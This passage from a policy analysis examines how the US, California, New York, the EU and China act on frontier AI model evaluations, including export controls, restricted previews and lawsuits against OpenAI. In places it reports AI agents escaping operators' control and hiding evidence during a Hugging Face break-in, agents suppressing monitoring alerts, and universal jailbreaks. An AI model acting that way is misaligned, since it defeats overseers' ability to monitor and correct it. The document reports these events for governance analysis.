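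On 26 June OpenAI released a preview to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each of them. In its announcement, OpenAI put it more mildly, saying it had "shared" their participation with the government, but in a memo to staff quoted in the press, Altman described approval "customer by customer".

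OpenAI's test results could support either side. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. That supports the White House's comparison. But in trials on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some components of an attack without assembling a complete one. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its Critical threshold for hacking, so the company's framework did not require it to withhold the model from the public. OpenAI had also spent more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks.

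Officials have not published a result that led to the request. They knew about the model's abilities from a month of previews, and they had just been through the Fable affair. They most likely wanted any model as good at hacking as Mythos to go through a government check before release. One official had told Axios almost exactly this on the weekend after the Fable order. This amounted to an unwritten rule, and the classified benchmark that could have defined "Mythos level" was not due until August.

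Testing mattered more once the preview began. CAISI evaluated the model, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, and the government supported a wider launch as long as the additional tests raised no concerns. Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised problems and OpenAI resolved them, according to Quartz (2026). The administration then approved a general release, which began on 9 July, 13 days after the preview.

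At least one serious problem turned up before the public launch, when UK AISI found universal jailbreaks in the model. American officials may have used that finding in their decision, but the public record doesn't show that they did. It also isn't publicly known what CAISI found, which problems OpenAI had to fix, or whether any result would have delayed the launch further.

While government agencies were reviewing OpenAI's models, the administration was also discussing taking a share in the company, and Altman confirmed on launch day that the talks were continuing. Nothing suggests that the talks influenced the review. But a government that may soon profit from a company's products should not have its own agency approve them unless the agency publishes enough for others to check its work.

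### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished its voluntary testing framework by the 1 August deadline, and on 4 August officials went over it with selected companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies would see the details. The executive order required the benchmark to be classified but did not require the rest of the framework to be secret.

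People who had heard the framework's contents told Axios that it applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, neither of which it clearly defines. During the review, developers would limit their own employees' access to the model, store it securely and log who used it. Officials from several agencies would share the work. The government encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to their final form. This avoids testing an early version that the developer later changes, but it leaves less time to fix anything the testers find.

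The framework exempts open-weight models. It would not cover Kimi K2.7, which could reproduce what Fable did in Amazon's report, or even a much stronger open model. The exemption has a practical basis, since nobody can recall published weights, but that is a reason to test such models before publication.

*NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late August that the NSA had a key role in the program but that its deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

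By then CAISI had also stopped publishing reports on models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, from the week of Fable's launch, that officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. Its internal evaluations were to continue. The pause is a large part of why there is so little evidence in the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases. A year earlier CAISI had published detailed figures on DeepSeek's weaknesses, but in June it published nothing comparable about the American models the government was restricting.

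In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent head. Two former officials say in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could now alter or suppress findings, while others think the centre might gain influence and money from being closer to the president. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

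The centre still publishes general guidance, but it doesn't show how particular models performed. In October, for example, the centre issued advice with the NSA and the cybersecurity agency on handling agents that escape their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### Is this a security review or a licence?

Government review is easy to justify, because a model that can break into banks or power networks endangers people who never agreed to use it, and an intelligence agency knows things about attackers that a company doesn't. There are also good reasons to keep some of the results secret, since a detailed benchmark could help attackers choose a model or help developers train for the test.

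Neither company objected to testing itself. Altman said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea", but added, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*). OpenAI argued that the arrangement kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending against hackers. Anthropic went further and said the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it used a fair and transparent process set out in law.

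A test can show that a model is too dangerous for general sale, but not which 20 companies should have it. That choice depends on which companies run important systems, which ones officials trust and perhaps which ones have political connections. The executive order gives no criteria for trusted partners, so a company that officials leave out has no stated standard to cite in challenging the decision.

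Critics also say the result amounts to licensing. One person familiar with the Fable order called it "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies will not want to cross the White House. The order's ban on licensing doesn't prevent this, since it limits only what that section of the order authorizes, and the Fable controls rested on export law. That use of export law may not survive a legal challenge. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because it relied on powers that were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. Lutnick's own description also sounded much like licensing. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable.

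An unofficial licence may be worse for smaller developers than a formal one. Nolan (2026) reports that critics worry a private rulebook favours the companies allowed to read it. The Cato Institute (2026), which generally opposes regulation, objects that outsiders will not learn the criteria, the companies covered or the reasons for a decision.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, with nobody outside qualified to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models against the standard, while the benchmark stays classified. These centres already have secure facilities and staff who work with the agencies, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would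 still make the final decision. Separately, the government would publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organization does.

Such assessors would be more independent of the developers than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already pays several of them, and they might hesitate to tell an important customer that its threshold is wrong. The proposal would therefore be better at catching technical errors than at catching political pressure. Letting the assessors tell Congress when an agency had overruled them would also help.

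Some members of Congress want to make the review compulsory. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a November 2026 bill that would require developers to give the NSA access for 30 days, or 60 if it needed longer. Unlike the June order, the bill would attach a consequence to a bad result, because developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so officials could not hold it up by leaving the tests unfinished.

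### Which kind of use fits

In the Fable case, the decision to act looks like a mixture of instrumental and political use. Amazon's result prompted the decision, but officials also seem to have used the result to support controls that the NSA already wanted. The later negotiations were closer to instrumental use, since the testers reportedly rejected one fix and Anthropic had to produce another before its models could return.

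The restriction on GPT-5.6 fits Weiss's interactive model better. Officials, company engineers and testers discussed the model for weeks and arrived at a staged release that was not dictated by any single score. Weiss's enlightenment model also applies in part, because what officials had learned from Mythos shaped their idea of the danger. The final approval may have been an instrumental use of the results, but it would look the same if the administration had already decided to let OpenAI launch in July.

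A few records could change these judgements.

| Record | Would suggest that results decided | Would suggest that other concerns decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The date of the government's first test of Amazon's jailbreak | Before the letter of 12 June | After the letter |
| The government's comparison of Fable with weaker models | The jailbreak gave access to abilities that weaker models lacked | No comparison, or no difference |
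| Drafts of the export controls | The first draft followed Amazon's call | A finished draft existed before Fable's launch |
| The reasons for rejecting Anthropic's first repairs | Attacks that still worked | General doubts about the company |
| CAISI's conditions for releasing GPT-5.6 | Specific faults, with a retest of each | No conditions, or a launch date agreed beforehand |

Officials could release most of this without helping an attacker. Dates and drafts contain no hacking techniques, and Anthropic has already described Amazon's method in general terms and blocked it. The government could publish the rest as edited reports, with redaction statements like METR's. Congress could also ask for the full versions in a closed session, and members could then say publicly whether the tests came before the decisions.

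## Whether legal duties make results count

The US government used export controls to restrict Fable 5 because Congress had passed no law on what should follow a bad safety result. California, New York, the European Union and China have laws on testing AI models. Such laws could force companies to act on their test results, or could just produce paperwork, a known risk when companies are required to use evaluation results.

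California and New York require developers to publish their evaluation results. The EU requires developers to assess risks and keep them acceptable, and China requires developers to pass prescribed tests before offering a service to the public.

### A duty to publish: California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It puts most of its duties on large developers, defined as companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA, a database of AI laws).

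On or before the day such a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. It can publish these in a system card. The company may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but it must describe what it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 also requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover how the company sets capability thresholds and how it reviews test results when deciding on a release. But the state doesn't set the thresholds or a maximum level of risk. So a company could find that its model was dangerous, publish the finding and release the model anyway without breaking SB 53, as long as its own framework allowed this.

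Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is under 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in this group. If a week's delay would cost more than the fine, the fine alone gives the company little reason to wait, though a lawsuit could also damage its reputation.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes nearly the same duties as California's law to publish results and follow a framework (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also banned the release of any model that would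 create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendment dropped that ban, so New York moved from restricting releases to requiring documents, as California did after the veto of SB 1047.

Both states require reports of "critical safety incidents", within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but they define these narrowly. Most kinds involve deaths, injuries or damage on the scale of a catastrophe. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents that broke into Hugging Face hid evidence of their actions, so the break-in might qualify, but a company could argue that it does not.

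Illinois will go further in 2027. Its law has similar requirements and adds independent audits of compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The audits can show whether a company kept its promises, but not necessarily whether those promises were good enough.

These laws may not last in their current form. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

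### A duty to keep risk acceptable: the European Union

The EU AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate these models, including by attacking them as an adversary would, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft.

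These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them with fines followed a year later. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself and call for a recall.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Its Safety and Security chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories define measurable risk tiers, leave a safety margin, and go ahead with a model only if they determine that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must add safeguards, or restrict, delay or withdraw the model.

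They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they cannot find any or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. They send the EU AI Office a report on the model by the time it goes on the market, with a short extension in some cases.

This is a stronger duty than California's because a company can't satisfy it by publishing a bad result and launching anyway. But the company still judges first what is acceptable, and OpenAI's governance framework, written partly for this law, sets no numerical limit. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the launch, so the duty constrains companies only if they expect the Commission to challenge weak reasoning. The Code is also voluntary. Meta declined to sign it, and a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

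### A duty to pass: China

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. Under these rules, a provider whose public service could influence opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies that use a model only internally or for research, without offering it to the public, are exempt.

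A technical standard from 2024, which became a national standard in 2025, specifies the tests.

| What the provider tests | Minimum sample | Required result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | at least 96% acceptable |
| Answers, from a bank of at least 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | refuses at least 95% |
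| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | refuses at most 5% |

The last test includes questions about China's political system and history that the model should answer, so a provider cannot pass by making the model refuse anything sensitive.

The large sample makes the result fairly precise. If a model would give acceptable answers to 88% of all such questions, it has only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on a random sample of 1,000. Such a result is much harder to dispute than 30 successes on a 50-task hacking test. However, providers write their own question banks and could train a model to pass them, so regulators also test the services themselves.

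These tests can determine whether a model is released. A provider that fails can't properly register, and regulators can order it to correct problems or suspend the service. But the tests mainly concern content. The standard lists 31 risks, including violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of people's rights. It doesn't measure how much a model would help a novice make a pathogen. Binding tests make companies pay attention to whatever the government chooses to measure, which can include political obedience.

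### How drug approval differs

Before a drug can be sold in the United States, its maker must submit evidence that it is safe and "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that it is effective. The Food and Drug Administration then decides whether to approve it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the maker usually has to run more studies or give up.

Suppose a developer's tests cannot rule out that its model would help novices make a biological weapon.

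| System | Who decides on the release | What the result requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California and New York | The developer | It must follow its own framework and publish a summary |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer, though the Commission can step in | It may release the model only if it determines that the risk is acceptable |
| China | The regulator, through registration | Nothing directly, because the required tests don't measure this |
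| Rules like those for drugs | The regulator | The developer must supply better evidence before release |

Drugs are easier to regulate this way than AI models because a drug stays the same after its trials and its maker seeks approval for particular uses. Developers update models every few months, and customers use them for almost anything. The available tests might also be unable to prove a capable model safe, however long its developer waited. A drug-style rule would then amount to a ban. Some people would welcome that, but they should argue for a ban openly.

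### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The earliest public dispute over SB 53 began about a month after it took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the law by failing to follow its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

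The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have launched the model without the safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour that its framework requires at this level. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the hacking ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that its experts and Safety Advisory Group agreed.

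OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the new model's system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the documents were unambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI has no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relies on proxies.

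The breach remains an allegation, since the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

Even so, under SB 53 a court could decide what OpenAI's framework meant, whereas critics could only complain when Anthropic decided that its weapons threshold should not be read literally. An honest misreading might not be a complete defence, because the law excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it lists failure to follow a framework as a separate violation without that exception.

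### California's suit against OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI in a 4 August letter that it might have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. California opened a formal investigation in September and sued on 16 November.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The state also says OpenAI assured the public that its tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that, according to Bonta's office, the company has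 obstructed the state's inquiries and has admitted losing control of agents at least 80 times during testing.

OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit reportedly rests on California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance, not SB 53. This may be because of the remedy. SB 53 provides for modest fines, but Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. Attorneys general have mostly used broad consumer-protection laws in AI cases, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit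 Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). General laws may therefore give evaluation results legal consequences before AI-specific laws do.

The suit also shows how a test result can become evidence against the company that published it. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that knows about a danger and ignores it is in a worse legal position than one that never knew. This gives companies a reason to act on bad results, but also a reason not to look for them or write them down. Laws that require testing and publication reduce the incentive to avoid finding or recording bad results.

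### Florida's request for an injunction

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, mainly over harm to ChatGPT's users, including children. On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), it would stop OpenAI from developing any new model without independent safeguards and third-party approval. The injunction would be stricter than a ban on releasing unapproved models, because it would apply before there was a finished model to test.

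Uthmeier argued from OpenAI's own warnings, writing that its leaders had asked the government to "tie them to the mast" and that Florida was answering their "cry for help". OpenAI responded that it had just paused training its most capable models and would resume only when confident in additional safeguards.

So far, the only reported decision is about which court should hear the case. A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). No court had ruled on the injunction request by the end of that month, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.

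If the judge granted the request as reported, someone would still have to decide who could approve a model and what evidence to require. A court can impose an approval system quickly, but it is poorly equipped to set technical standards and revise them as models change.

### Do enforceable promises become weaker promises?

Supporters of publication laws say that companies can break the promises in voluntary frameworks without legal consequences, and that these laws fix this basic problem. Under SB 53, outsiders can compare a company's framework with its release and report any discrepancy to the attorney general. Companies also have to publish results while people are still deciding whether to trust the model.

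A little evidence suggests that SB 53 has sped up publication. xAI took more than a month to publish its results for Grok 4 in 2025, but six days for Grok 4.5 in July 2026, when the law was in force. Six days would still be too late if the law covered the model. Two launches by one company also can't show what caused the improvement.

The opposite worry is that companies will promise less once their promises can be used against them. For example, two companies might have models that both score 60% on a hacking test. One has promised extra safeguards at 50%, and the other has promised to make a balanced judgement. If both launch without the safeguards, only the company with the stricter promise has clearly broken its framework, and its lawyers will probably suggest vaguer wording next time.

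SB 53 does little to prevent this. A company's framework must cover ten subjects, but the company chooses its own commitments. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification, so it could apparently relax a rule just before a launch and explain the change several weeks later. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, described the law's minimum as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and being honest about it.

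It is hard to tell whether companies are already responding this way. In the month after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but it blamed competition. OpenAI dropped its "medium" risk limit months before California passed the law. Companies were willing to weaken their promises without legal pressure. The law may increase that willingness, or the duty to justify changes may reduce it.

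A minimum standard set by someone outside the company would help, because the company could not escape it by rewriting its own framework. The EU's requirement that risks be acceptable is a loose standard of this kind. Its advantage over SB 53 will be small if the Commission accepts whatever companies consider acceptable.

### Proposals for binding gates

Some AI executives now support stronger rules. In a November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei calls for compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators working inside the laboratories. He would let the government block risky training and have developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

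The power to block would make a bad result binding even if executives disagreed with it. The waiting period would apply whatever the tests found. It would give testers the time they often lack, but it would change a release decision only if someone had the power to extend the wait.

OpenAI asked Congress in September for mandatory national rules on advanced AI. Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation* reports that it also supported four state bills, including ones on independent safety assessments and standards for auditors. Later that month, executives of top AI companies met President Trump and endorsed a federal approach that favours self-regulation, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. A company that supports a national standard may want a strict one, or a mild one that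 replaces stricter state laws. Which one it wants will be clear only when it takes a position on a particular bill, such as the proposal to make NSA reviews compulsory.

California is setting up some of what a binding system would need. Two laws signed on 9 September create a register of AI auditors and a voluntary higher tier of state-approved verifiers. Auditors can't check their own earlier work or take a job where a financial interest would likely impair their objectivity. But the laws don't require any developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. An audit can help reduce a company's liability for harm, so companies may seek one mainly as legal protection. Governor Newsom has since ordered faster implementation and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

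David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The concern is reasonable, because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. If required tests cost $20 million, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4% of it on them, while a company with $20 billion would spend 0.1%. Large companies can also afford staff who sit on standards committees and know the regulators.

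The revenue limits in the state laws spare small developers most of the paperwork. They would work less well for a gate, because a small company can also build a dangerous model. A government could apply the gate only to models above a certain capability and pay for part of the testing. Amodei's waiting period might help smaller rivals catch up, since it would apply mostly to companies with the strongest models. Developers of open-weight models would find a gate hardest to pass, because anyone can remove the models' safeguards. That difficulty may accurately reflect the risk, but it would also favour companies that sell access to closed models.

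### What enforcement record would settle the question

To show that the law makes results count, we would need a case in which a company tested properly, published a bad result on time, launched in breach of its framework, and then had to withdraw the model or add safeguards. A fine for a missing system card would show only that a state enforces disclosure requirements. A ruling on a complaint like the one about GPT-5.3-Codex would also show whether courts accept a company's own reading of its rules.

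Enforcement is likely to increase. New York announced a unit in November that will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). A lack of cases could mean either that companies obey the law or that nobody checks. Regulators could find out which by auditing a random sample of releases and publishing how many followed the company's framework.

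Researchers could test whether the laws lead companies to make weaker promises by counting the numerical thresholds and firm commitments to stop in frameworks from before and after the laws took effect. Companies below the revenue limit would be a rough comparison group. If the large companies' frameworks became vaguer while the others' did not, the laws would be a likely cause.

For the EU, the most useful record would be the AI Office's replies to the reports it receives, especially any replies that led a company to delay a launch or change its safeguards. California's records will reveal less. Large developers must regularly send summaries of the risks from their internal use of models to the state, but these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The state's annual reports on safety incidents, which start in 2027, will be anonymized and will combine figures from different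 companies.

Lawsuits may reveal more. If California's case against OpenAI reaches discovery, the state can demand internal messages about what the company knew from its tests and when. Those messages could show whether anyone proposed stopping the tests, who rejected the proposal, and whether they discussed the company's legal duties.
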